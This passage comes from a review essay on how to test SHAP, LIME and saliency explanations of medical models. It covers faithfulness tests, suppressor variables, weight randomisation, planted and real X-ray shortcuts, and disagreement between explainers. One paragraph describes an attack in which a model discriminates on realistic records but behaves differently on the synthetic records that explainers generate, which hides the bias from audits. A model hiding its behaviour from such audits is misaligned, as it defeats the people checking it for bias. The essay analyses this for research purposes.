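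*Neuro-semantic graph fusion for explainable depression risk trajectory mapping* compared separately trained models. Over ten runs, SHAP scores for the 20 most important words in online posts had an average correlation of 0.94. The researchers then removed the top 1, 3, 5 or 10 words and found a correlation of 0.89 between the fall in the model's confidence and the total SHAP score of the removed words. If they pooled the results for all four set sizes, much of that correlation was unavoidable, because removing ten words usually removes more total score and lowers confidence more than removing one. Comparing different sets of the same size would be a better test.

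In *A systematic evaluation of explainable AI methods*, Zuo, Yang and Zhao (2026) trained 50 models for each of 15 cancer types and measured how well the top 100 genes agreed between folds. They also counted how many of those genes were related to survival or appeared in cancer databases. They call stability a "robust proxy" for biological validity, but none of these measures tests whether the attributions match the model's predictions. They could have tested this by running a deletion test on the 750 models they had already trained.

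### Measuring faithfulness in every fold

A researcher who has saved the models from cross-validation can add a faithfulness test without any further training. Chen, Huang and colleagues, for instance, already explained the held-out patients in all 50 of their splits. The extra steps for each fold would be:

1. Rank the features for each held-out patient, using that fold's model.
2. Replace the top features with values from the training patients and record the fall in the prediction.
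3. Replace the same number of features chosen at random, several times, and subtract the average fall.
4. Average the differences over the held-out patients to get one faithfulness score for the fold.

The report should give the mean and standard deviation of these scores, and the worst fold's score. The explainer that swaps *a* and *b* would rank the features identically in every fold, but its score for deleting the top feature would always be 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The standard deviation would be zero, so a small spread is reassuring only if the mean is well above zero.

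*A Self-explainable Model of Long Time Series* used a similar procedure. It trained each model with five random seeds, masked the highest-ranked inputs and divided the standard deviation of the fall in AUC by the mean fall. This ratio measures how consistent the explanations' faithfulness is, although the paper interprets a low ratio as a sign that the explanations themselves are consistent. Masking could lower the AUC by the same amount in two refitted models even if their explanations were entirely different.

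Some of the spread between folds arises because each held-out group contains few patients, and repeated measurements from one person need extra care. Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026), in *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, tested explanations of 125 heartbeats from only 17 people. Resampling whole people instead of single heartbeats made the confidence intervals for faithfulness materially wider. As with importance scores, overlapping training sets can also make an interval calculated across the folds too narrow.

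If the rankings differ between folds, a deletion test can help explain why. The researcher takes patients that neither of two models was trained on and deletes features from the first model's inputs, once in the order of its own ranking and once in the order of the second model's. If the first model's predictions fall faster with its own ranking, the explanations are picking up a real difference between the models. If the predictions fall equally fast with both rankings, the disagreement probably comes from noise in the explainer or from features that have nearly the same effect on the prediction.

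## Experiments in which the right answer is known

A deletion test can show whether an explanation matches the model, but not whether the model has learnt anything true about patients. With real records, nobody can be sure which features are related to the outcome or, if the model is a large network, which ones it relies on. Researchers can avoid this problem by designing experiments in which they know how the explanations should behave. If they simulate the patients, they know which features are related to the outcome. If they replace a model's learnt weights with random numbers, its explanations should change. They can also add a tag to the X-rays of one diagnosis and train a model until it depends on the tag, which the explanation should then highlight. They can then check directly whether explanations that agree with each other are also correct.

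### Ten true signals among a thousand features

*RoSHAP* introduces a score that rewards features for being stable across refits. The procedure draws a bootstrap sample, fits a model to it, computes SHAP values for the patients left out, and adds up each feature's absolute values over those patients. After many refits, each feature's score is

$$\text{RoSHAP}=(1-P_0)\,\frac{m^2}{s}$$

where *P*₀ is the share of refits in which the feature's total was zero, *m* is the median of its nonzero totals, and *s* is the standard deviation of its totals. Suppose two features both have a median of 10. If one is never zero and has a standard deviation of 2, it scores 100/2 = 50. If the other is zero in 20% of refits and has a standard deviation of 5, it scores 0.8 × 100/5 = 16.

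The researchers tested the score on 600 simulated cases with 1,000 features, ten of them true signals and 990 noise. Each signal's average differed between the two outcome classes, most for x₁ and least for x₁₀. The researchers fitted boosted trees with XGBoost and ranked the features in several ways.

| Ranking | True signals in the top 12 | Rank of x₁, the strongest signal | Two lowest-ranked signals |
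|---|---|---|---|
| RoSHAP, 1,000 refits | 8 | 1 | 53 and 85 |
| RoSHAP, 10 refits | 8 | 2 | 95 and 317 |
| SHAP, single run | 5 | 669 | 669 and 670 |
| LIME | 6 | 2 | 960 and 999 |

The paper's text reports four signals in the top 12 for the single SHAP run, but its table lists five. That run gave x₁ a score of exactly zero, even though x₁ had a nonzero total in all 1,000 refits. XGBoost's own importance measure also gave x₁ a positive score, which is impossible if the model never uses it. The single run was either extremely unlucky or different in some unreported way, so it is a poor guide to what one run usually finds. A fairer test would repeat the single run many times and report the average number of signals recovered. It would also rank the features by their plain average SHAP value over the same refits, because averaging alone may account for most of the improvement.

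Even with 1,000 refits, the ranking placed four noise features in the top 12. x₁₀, the weakest signal by design, came 12th, while the stronger signals x₈ and x₉ came 53rd and 85th. This is probably because every refit resampled the same 600 cases, so the same chance patterns affected every refit. By a rough calculation, chance alone would make about seven of the 990 noise features differ between the classes as much as x₁₀ is expected to. Averaging over more refits would not remove these patterns, just as it would not remove an explainer's bias. Refitting on the same cases would not reveal them either, but simulating a new set of 600 cases would.

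The paper argues that ten refits can be enough, partly because of a proof that a feature's total is approximately normally distributed. The proof assumes that different patients' scores for a feature are independent, but scores within one refit are not, because they come from the same model. If that model drops the feature, every patient's score becomes zero. The simulation is better support, since ten refits put as many signals in the top 12 as 1,000 did, though the two weakest-ranked signals fell further down the ranking.

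The simulation tests whether a ranking recovers signals in the data, not whether it is faithful to one model. If a fitted model never used x₁, the correct score for x₁ in that model would be zero, even if x₁ is a signal in the data.

Real patient data has no such list of true signals. In a dataset of 72 leukaemia samples with 7,129 gene measurements, three models classified their test samples perfectly, but their top three genes differed substantially. The researchers could only compare the methods by how well new models predicted the type of leukaemia from each method's top genes.

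### A feature that helps the model but is unrelated to the disease

Recovering signals becomes harder when the data include a suppressor variable, a feature that carries no information about the outcome on its own but improves the model's predictions. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. Suppose a blood marker indicates a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs between the sexes. A model can diagnose the disease more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level, even though sex is unrelated to the disease.

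The simplest version has two features. Let *S* be the disease signal and *N* an unrelated baseline, and suppose that

$$x_1=S+N,\qquad x_2=N,\qquad \text{outcome}=S$$

The model *x*₁ − *x*₂ predicts the outcome perfectly because the baseline cancels out. If *S* and *N* are independent standard normal variables, the marginal SHAP scores are *x*₁ and −*x*₂. For a patient with *S* = 0.5 and *N* = 1.5, the model predicts 0.5, which SHAP divides into +2.0 for *x*₁ and −1.5 for *x*₂.

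Over many patients, the average absolute score is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 for *x*₂. It is √2 times as large for *x*₁, or about 1.13, because *x*₁ has twice the variance. The share of *x*₂ is therefore

$$\frac{0.80}{0.80+1.13}\approx 41\%$$

although its correlation with the outcome is zero. It can even rank first. If the hospital measured the marker twice and the model gave each reading half the weight, each reading would get 29% and *x*₂ would still get 41%.

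These scores would pass the checks described so far. The outcome contains no noise, so every refit of a linear regression gives the same weights and the same ranking. Setting *x*₂ to its average of zero changes the prediction by exactly its SHAP score, so the explanation passes a deletion test for faithfulness. Stability selection would not reject *x*₂ either, because its true coefficient in the linear model is −1. A selection guarantee can show that a feature adds information once the others are known, but a clinician may take it to mean that patients with high values are more likely to be ill.

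The scores are faithful only in a limited sense, though. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that the output of such a model is statistically independent of the suppressor. If a patient's baseline rises by 1, both *x*₁ and *x*₂ rise by 1 and the prediction stays the same. The score for *x*₂ describes what happens if *x*₂ changes alone, as it would after a data-entry error, but not what happens when the patient's baseline actually changes.

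Conditional SHAP values do not solve the problem, although they give *x*₂ a smaller share in this example, about 31%. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derived formulas for a similar two-class problem and found that both versions of SHAP credit the suppressor. So do LIME, Integrated Gradients and two tests that remove or shuffle a feature. Chen and colleagues' recommendation to use conditional values when looking for biological relationships would therefore be misleading here.

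One simple remedy is to calculate the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which Haufe and others proposed in 2014 as the "activation pattern". In the example it is 1 for *x*₁ and, correctly, 0 for the suppressor, *x*₂. However, it doesn't measure how the model uses a feature. Entering *x*₂ wrongly would still change the prediction, so a hospital checking the effect of such an error would need the SHAP score.

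Haufe and colleagues argue that a method suitable for checking models, making discoveries or finding treatments should give weight only to features statistically associated with the outcome. In the terms used here, they require disease relevance, and a method can fail that requirement while describing the model correctly. Their examples are a strong argument against reading a SHAP ranking as a list of risk factors. They also complicate bias audits, since a high score for sex may mean that the model is removing the effect of sex from another measurement.

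### Simulated images

To see how often this happens with more features, Wilming and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels. The disease signal appeared in the upper and lower left corners, and an unrelated pattern in the upper left and upper right. A model could therefore use the upper right corner to cancel the interference in the upper left. They trained linear classifiers on images with different signal strengths and measured how well each explainer separated signal pixels from the rest.

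With the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, but most explainers still gave considerable weight to the upper right corner. LIME's median AUC for separating correct from incorrect pixels levelled off at about 0.6, not far above chance. SHAP did moderately well when set to account for correlations between features. The activation pattern came close to a perfect score, partly because the test suited it. The signal was linear, and a pixel counted as correct if it was associated with the class.

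Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, made the task harder. They hid T-shaped and L-shaped figures in 64-by-64-pixel images and tested 16 explainers on three types of model. In some tasks the model had to recognise a figure wherever it appeared, or judge whether two figures had the same or opposite brightness. The backgrounds were random noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so pixels outside a figure can act as suppressors, and most explainers did worse on smoothed noise than on random noise.

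A simple edge detector, which highlights outlines without using the model, beat nearly all the explainers on two of the tasks with smoothed backgrounds. Its maps would also be perfectly stable across refits. Its success calls for some caution, because Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the figures stood out clearly in one of those tasks, which favours an edge detector. The three types of model produced quite different explanations even when they were similarly accurate.

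The task with two figures shows a weakness in the definition of a correct feature. Each figure is equally likely to be bright or dark in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the class by itself, and only the combination of the figures is informative. Clark and colleagues sensibly count the pixels of both figures as correct, but a strict test of each feature's own association with the outcome would reject them all. The same could happen with two genes that affect a disease only in combination.

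More realistic images gave a somewhat more encouraging result. *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification* (2023) used brain scans with artificial lesions that resemble white matter damage. It found a strong correlation between how well a network classified the scans and how well its explanations located the lesions. At equal accuracy, networks first trained on other MRI data had better explanations. Accuracy can therefore be a useful sign that explanations are relevant to the disease when the lesions are the only difference between the classes, but real datasets seldom guarantee this condition.

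### Randomising the model

Simulated data let researchers decide what is true of the patients. To test whether an explanation depends on the model, they can instead change the model so much that the explanation should change too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues popularised this approach in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a network's learnt weights with random ones in all layers at once, cumulatively from one layer to the next, or in only one layer at a time, and compared the saliency maps before and after. For the model *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, a gradient explanation is the pair of weights (*w*₁, *w*₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. A related check compares a normally trained network with one trained on shuffled labels.

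High agreement is a bad result in this test, though it is a good one in a refitting check. The program that prints "lactate, age, pulse rate" for every model would fail. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the saliency methods in the 2018 study fully passed. For most of the methods, the map of a handwritten zero looked very similar whether the network was trained on real or random labels. Some numerical measures detected differences between maps that looked alike, so the result depended partly on how the maps were compared.

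*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questioned whether the earlier failures were the explainers' fault. If an image contains one digit on an empty background, there is little else for a map to highlight, whatever the network has learnt. The paper therefore used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant that alters how the gradient passes through the network, both highlighted the right object and passed. The paper concludes that this kind of check gives no reason to prefer one over the other, but keeps the principle that an explanation should depend on the model.

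Passing is also weak evidence of faithfulness. An explainer that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator would pass, because its map would change completely when the weights were randomised, but its maps would be meaningless. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) overinterprets the test by taking the low similarity between maps as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The result shows that its maps depend on the weights, but they could still highlight the wrong regions.

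### Cues planted in X-rays

A network that works well for the wrong reason is a more realistic danger in a hospital than one with random weights. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately created networks with this flaw in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. One task was to estimate the age group of a child's bones from a hand X-ray. They added a hospital tag reading "MGH", a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of children before puberty, so that the network could use the cue instead of the bones.

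The researchers then confirmed that the network relied on the cue by adding it to images that the network had placed in other age groups and counting how many moved to the pre-puberty group. They classed a network as reliant on the cue if more than 85% of the images moved, and as normal if fewer than 10% moved, whichever cue was added. This direct test of the model established the right answer before they looked at any explanation.

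If a network relies on the tag, its ideal map highlights only the tag. The researchers compared maps using a measure of visual similarity on which two random images score close to 0 and identical images score 1. All the maps in the table are for images with the tag.

| Explainer | Reliant network's map and the ideal map | Normal network's map and the same ideal map | The two networks' maps |
|---|---|---|---|
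| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but only somewhat less when the network ignored it. The last column compares the two networks' maps to test whether agreement between models indicates that the maps are faithful. Because only one network depended on the tag, faithful maps should have differed sharply, but the actual maps were moderately similar. Guided backpropagation had the highest agreement between the networks and also the most false highlighting of the tag for the normal network.

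The blurred background was harder to detect, and all four explainers performed poorly on it even when the researchers knew what to look for. A blur has no clear outline, so a map that highlights it may seem to highlight nothing in particular.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked whether someone who didn't know about the tag could discover it from ordinary images. They compared the reliant and normal networks' maps on images without the tag and concluded that the explainers would not reveal the problem. Their figures support this best for guided backpropagation, whose maps had a similarity of 0.75. For the other three explainers, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39, which they class as weak. Interpreting those figures would require knowing how similar the maps of two normal networks are when the networks are trained with different seeds. If that similarity were also about 0.37, the difference between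 the reliant and normal networks would reveal nothing about the tag.

An explanation of an image without the tag cannot highlight the tag, which also supports the conclusion. In a separate experiment, 200 participants judged whether to recommend a model that classified dog breeds. When participants were not told about possible false cues, no explainer led them to clearly reject a model that relied on one. Among those who were warned, only the group that saw scores for named concepts, including the cue itself, rejected the model, while the group that saw SmoothGrad maps did not. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues.

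### Shortcuts in real X-rays

Medical datasets contain similar cues that nobody planted, called shortcuts. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a pneumonia model that relied on markings specific to each hospital instead of on the lungs. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the markings helped predict it. Another shortcut is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A model can learn to recognise the drain instead of the collapsed lung, which makes the model least useful for patients who have not yet been treated.

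Researchers who already suspect a shortcut like this can expose it without new data. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) excluded X-rays with drains from two large public collections and found that the models performed worse on the remaining images.

Some shortcuts are invisible. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites evidence that networks can predict a patient's race from several kinds of medical image in which experts see no sign of it. Overall image quality can also be a shortcut. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that networks built to detect differences in sharpness or contrast could separate COVID-19 X-rays from others in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled. A map that highlights parts of the lungs would do little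 to reveal such a shortcut, since sharpness affects the whole image.

The best-known study of the problem is DeGrave, Janizek and Lee's *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). They started with a model representative of those in dozens of published studies. They then made small variations on it and eventually examined hundreds of models, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The models performed worse on new datasets. To find out what the models had relied on, they used saliency methods and networks that generate artificial images, and in many cases they found a shortcut. The fall in performance had already revealed a problem before the explanations helped identify it.

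Ordinary cross-validation could not have produced that warning, because folds from the same sources contain the same shortcut. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of X-rays from patients with and without COVID-19, and a marker appears on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. A model that uses only the marker will be about 90% accurate in every fold, and a faithful explanation will highlight the marker every time. At a hospital where the marker is equally common in both groups, the same model will be right only half the time.

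At least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals. The Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington, reports that it was unclear whether anyone used the model for patient care. Doctors mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests.

Data from other sources are the most general safeguard because they can expose a shortcut that nobody has thought of, but only if they don't share that shortcut. Diagnostic Imaging's *Shortcuts are bad even for AI* reports that the findings also contradict the belief that confounding is less dangerous when datasets come from similar sources. If a second hospital also puts the marker mostly on the X-rays of patients with COVID-19, the model will appear to work there too.

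## Comparing attribution methods with each other

Researchers can also keep the model and the patients the same and change only the attribution method. If SHAP and LIME both rank lactate first, the result seems more believable than if only one of them did. But the two methods can share a faulty assumption, in which case their agreement adds little.

### SHAP against LIME on COVID-19 deaths

Shi and colleagues used records from five hospitals in Central Texas to study how social and economic factors relate to deaths from COVID-19. After they removed incomplete records, 18,368 remained, including 601 deaths. They trained an XGBoost model on 80% of these, using ten features such as age, gender, race, zip code, type of insurance and type of hospital visit. They split most of the categories into yes-or-no columns, which produced 19 columns in total.

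For each patient in the test set, Shi and colleagues compared the signs of the SHAP and LIME scores. On average, the two methods gave the same sign to 84.6% of the columns, or about 16 of the 19. The researchers also compared how the methods ranked the columns by importance. The Spearman correlation between the rankings was 0.69 for columns that both methods scored as raising the risk of death, and 0.82 for columns that both scored as lowering it. Shi and colleagues take this agreement as evidence that the explanations are reliable.

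This quantitative comparison overstates the agreement. The correlations leave out every column whose signs differed, and those are the clearest disagreements. The 19 columns also aren't independent. One records whether the patient is female and another whether the patient is male, so agreement on one makes agreement on the other likely. The average difference in rank was close to zero (−0.032), but this is weak evidence of agreement because positive and negative differences cancel out, and some columns were as many as 11 places apart.

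The agreement between SHAP and LIME also doesn't show whether the model predicted deaths well. The model identified only about 3% of the 118 deaths in the test set, and predicting that everyone survives would match its 97% accuracy. It may still have ranked patients by risk reasonably well, but the two methods could have agreed just as closely if it hadn't.

Shi and colleagues left correlations between features to future work. These correlations matter here because one of the leading features, Medicare, is correlated with age, since this American public insurance mainly covers people over 65.

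### How two methods can agree and both mislead

LIME and marginal SHAP can both change one feature without changing the features that normally go with it. Suppose a model uses only two features, being over 65 and having Medicare, and every patient in the data has both or neither.

| Over 65 | Medicare | Predicted risk | Occurs in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.10 | Yes |
| No | Yes | 0.60 | No |
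| Yes | No | 0.10 | No |
| Yes | Yes | 0.30 | Yes |

To explain the prediction for a patient with both features, SHAP can use a patient with neither as the baseline. If Medicare is added first, it raises the prediction by 0.50, and adding age then lowers it by 0.30. If age is added first, the prediction doesn't change, and adding Medicare then raises it by 0.20. Averaging over the two orders gives +0.35 for Medicare and −0.15 for age. A simple version of LIME, which fits a linear model with equal weights to the predictions for all four combinations of the two features, gives the same values.

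The methods agree perfectly that being over 65 lowers the risk. Yet the model gives every real patient over 65 a risk of 0.30 and every younger one a risk of 0.10. The negative score for age depends on the prediction of 0.60 for a kind of patient who never occurs in the data. Both explanations accurately describe what the model computes for these four records, but they mislead anyone who wants to know how it treats actual patients. Conditional SHAP would ignore the two impossible records and divide the credit equally, so comparing it with marginal SHAP would have exposed the problem.

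In general, suppose the correct score is φ, both explainers share an error *b*, and each also has an error of its own, *e*₁ or *e*₂. The difference between their scores is

$$(\phi+b+e_1)-(\phi+b+e_2)=e_1-e_2$$

The shared error cancels, so no amount of agreement can rule it out.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that KernelSHAP is a special case of LIME with a particular set of weights and no penalty for complexity. It also describes an attack by Slack and colleagues that exploits a weakness the two methods share. The attackers' model discriminates against a group in realistic records but behaves differently on the implausible records that LIME and KernelSHAP generate, which can prevent either method from revealing the discrimination.

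### The disagreement problem

In practice, explainers often disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) gave this problem its usual name in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all thought the raw scores of different explainers were not comparable. The interviewees counted it as a disagreement when the top features, their order or their signs differed.

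Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures:

- Feature agreement is the share of the top *k* features that appear in both lists.
- Rank agreement counts only shared features that have the same rank.
- Sign agreement counts only shared features that have the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same rank and the same sign.
- Rank correlation is the Spearman correlation over a chosen set of features.
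- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explainers put in the same order.

For example, suppose SHAP lists lactate, age and pulse rate, all raising the risk, while LIME lists lactate, pulse rate and age, with only age lowering it. Feature agreement is 1, sign agreement is 2/3, and rank agreement and signed rank agreement are both 1/3.

"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared six attribution methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk levels, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. The methods used enough samples for their scores to settle, so sampling noise was not the main cause of the disagreement.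 But some methods agreed closely on some data. On photographs divided into regions, the correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP was 0.90.

None of those datasets was medical, but Lombardi, Diacono and colleagues also found limited agreement on brain scans in *Explainable Deep Learning for Personalized Age Prediction With Brain Morphology* (2021). They predicted the ages of 378 healthy boys and men from 1,213 measurements per scan. For each hospital or research site they held out, they trained 100 networks on random 80% samples of the remaining scans, then averaged each person's SHAP and LIME scores over the networks. The correlation between the averaged SHAP and LIME scores was only 0.52.

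Differences between the networks can't explain much of that gap. LIME's scores from pairs of networks had an average correlation below 0.4. But even if that average were only 0.2, LIME's mean scores from two separate sets of 100 networks would have a correlation of about 0.96. Either SHAP and LIME were measuring different things in the same networks, or at least one of them had a systematic error.

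Lombardi and colleagues also listed, for each explainer, the features whose scores were most strongly related to age. At the strictest threshold, the two lists had one feature in common. The researchers consider SHAP more reliable because its scores were more stable and its list agreed with earlier findings about brain development and ageing. Neither stability nor agreement with earlier findings tests whether SHAP described the networks correctly.

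Data scientists seem to settle disagreements between attribution methods in much the same way. In a separate online study of 25 people by Krishna and colleagues, participants often chose an explanation because of the method's theory or publication date, or because it matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had met disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested measures such as faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, therefore describes 12 of these 14 people. The survey is useful early evidence that the problem existed, but it provides little evidence about hospitals or current practice.

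### Disagreement without an error

Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models may cause more disagreement between explainers because the true explanation is harder to find. Two explainers can also disagree when both are exactly right. One consistent conflict in the study's results was between the gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input. Take a linear risk score equal to 2 × lactate + 1 × age on standardised scales, and a patient with a lactate of 0.5 and an age of 3. The gradient is 2 for lactate and 1 for age, while the product is 1 for lactate and 3 for age. A doctor could reasonably want either the gradient, which is the effect of one more unit on the score, or the product, which is how much the current value contributes to it.

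*Can I Trust the Explainer?* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2019) gives another example, a program that scores film reviews. It returns 0.9 if a review contains "very good". If not, it returns 0.7 if the review contains "nice", or 0.6 if it contains "good" but not "nice". A review containing all these words scores 0.9, and the program never reaches its rule for "nice". The Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.117 for "very". "Nice" outranks "very" because Shapley values also count the effect a word would have had if other words had been missing.

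An explainer meant to find the words that produced this score should list "very" and "good" instead. Camburu and colleagues warn that comparing explainers with such different aims may not make sense. Even if LIME and SHAP agreed on "nice", the program would still not have used that word.

Some researchers judge a new explainer by how well it agrees with established ones. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) examined this practice on language tasks in *Order in the Court*. The average Kendall correlation between explainers was 0.43 for an older type of network and 0.11 for a transformer. These averages exclude pairs of closely related algorithms, which agree for reasons unrelated to quality. For example, Integrated Gradients and a SHAP method based on it had a correlation of 0.97 on one dataset. They argue that many different rankings may be equally faithful to one model, and advise against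 grading explainers by agreement unless the correct ranking is known.

Before treating a disagreement as meaningful, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same features. Researchers should then compare the baselines and the ways of filling in missing features, and measure each method's approximation error. The paper argues that disagreement between methods with different settings mostly reflects those settings. Agreement, however, is stronger evidence when the methods have little in common.

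### Combining and reconciling explainers

One response to disagreement is to merge several explanations into one. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) is one example of this approach, which dates back to at least 2019. Like averaging over refitted models, merging does not remove errors that the explanations share. It also makes sense only if the explainers estimate the same quantity. Averaging the two explanations of the linear risk score above gives 1.5 for lactate and 2 for age, values that measure neither the effect of one more unit nor the contribution of the current value.

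*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model so that explainers agree about it, and lets the developer control how much disagreement remains. This may make the model easier to explain, but the agreement is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right, because the training rewarded it.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreement between attribution methods to interactions and dependence between features, and tries to remove these causes. In a medical version of the paper's example, suppose a drug raises the risk for women and lowers it by the same amount for men, and half of the patients are women. A method that measures the drug's effect with the patient's sex unknown finds zero, because the two effects cancel, while a method that measures it with sex known finds a large effect. If researchers apply the methods to women and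 men separately, both give the same answer within each group.

When one method gives a feature a score of zero and another gives it a large effect, splitting the data into groups where the methods agree is more informative than averaging the two scores, because it shows what caused the conflict. Herbinger and colleagues prove that if two methods of the kinds they study fill in missing features in the same way, any disagreement between them comes from interactions between features. Their algorithm searches for groups in which the methods disagree least, so agreement within those groups is partly a result of the search and doesn't confirm that the scores are correct.

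### Two explainers and three chest X-ray networks

Changing the explainer can also change which model looks most stable. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. The networks, DenseNet201, ResNet50V2 and InceptionV3, had already been trained on ordinary photographs. The researchers trained only the final layer for ten passes through the training data, then trained all the layers for another ten, a step called fine-tuning.

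They compared maps from the eighth pass with maps from the nineteenth, when each network had an AUC above 0.99. They kept only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages, so that a change in a map could not result from a corrected diagnosis.

The maps came from two methods related to Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights every cell of a network's internal grids by its own gradient, while Grad-CAM++ gives each grid a single weight based on higher-order gradients. To measure overlap, Elangovan and Ting rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1, marked every point above 0.2, and calculated the Jaccard index of the two marked areas (the area marked in both maps divided by the area marked in either). They also calculated the ordinary correlation between the two maps, without applying a threshold.

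| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | **0.690** | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| InceptionV3 | **0.777** | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | **0.403** | **0.506** |

Measured by overlap, InceptionV3 was the most stable network under LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 was the most stable under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability depends on the combination of model and attribution method, and that a claim of stability based on one method should be limited to that method.

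The evidence for this reversal is weaker than these averages suggest. Tuberculosis accounts for 4% of the test images but 53% of the weight in the averages. Within individual classes, the ranking of DenseNet201 and InceptionV3 changed between the two methods only for pneumonia. A safer reading drops the class weights, which leaves InceptionV3 ahead by only 0.019 under LayerCAM, a negligible difference on the paper's own scale, and DenseNet201 clearly ahead under Grad-CAM++, by 0.127.

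The choice of measure made an even bigger difference. ResNet50V2 had the lowest overlap under both explainers but the highest correlation under both. The low threshold may be one reason, because if it marks most of an image, two maps will overlap heavily even when their patterns differ. Two random maps that each marked 80% of the image would have an overlap of about 0.67.

The general claim about model-explainer pairs still holds, almost by definition, because an explanation depends on both the model and the explainer. Lombardi and colleagues' study of refitted models supports it. For the same networks, the average correlation between refits was above 0.5 for SHAP and below 0.4 for LIME at every site. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) instead keeps SHAP fixed and compares models whose predictions agree. But a stability score also depends on the measure and on what the researchers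 varied, so naming only the model and the method isn't enough to interpret it.

Elangovan and Ting recommend DenseNet201 where explanations are critical, because its overlap was nearly the same under both methods. But each overlap score compares an explainer's maps only with its own earlier maps, so two explainers could have equal scores while highlighting different parts of the same X-ray.

The study also didn't test faithfulness, so it can't show whether the maps changed because fine-tuning had changed what the networks responded to. The researchers didn't resample the training patients either. Both explainers use gradients at the same layer of each network, so they could share errors. Elangovan and Ting acknowledge that other kinds of explainer still need testing.

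### Should the methods agree at all?

Elangovan and Ting discuss several objections, including that a single well-chosen explainer is enough. They reply that nobody has an accepted way to match explainers to networks, and that Grad-CAM's popularity in medical imaging reflects convention. They also answer the objection that unstable maps don't matter while predictions stay accurate, saying that doctors and regulators also need explanations they can trust.

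The most serious objection to comparing attribution methods is that they answer different questions, so they should be expected to disagree. Elangovan and Ting partly accept this but argue that it strengthens their case, because one method then cannot establish stability in general. This is a good reply to anyone who claims general stability from one method, but a weaker argument for testing several methods in every study. A hospital with one specific question needs a method that answers it, and the instability of a method that answers a different question is irrelevant.

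Their proposal that manufacturers name the attribution method when applying for medical device approval makes sense on either view, as does revalidating the explanations if the method changes. A hospital that validated LayerCAM maps and then switched to Grad-CAM++ would be showing its radiologists explanations that nobody had checked.

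## Comparing attributions with clinicians' judgement

An explanation can be stable and medically plausible but still wrong, so plausibility adds less to evidence of stability than one might expect. Many medical papers nevertheless argue that an explanation must be reliable because the feature ranking hardly changed when the researchers resampled the patients and the top features make medical sense.

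### A stable ranking that makes sense

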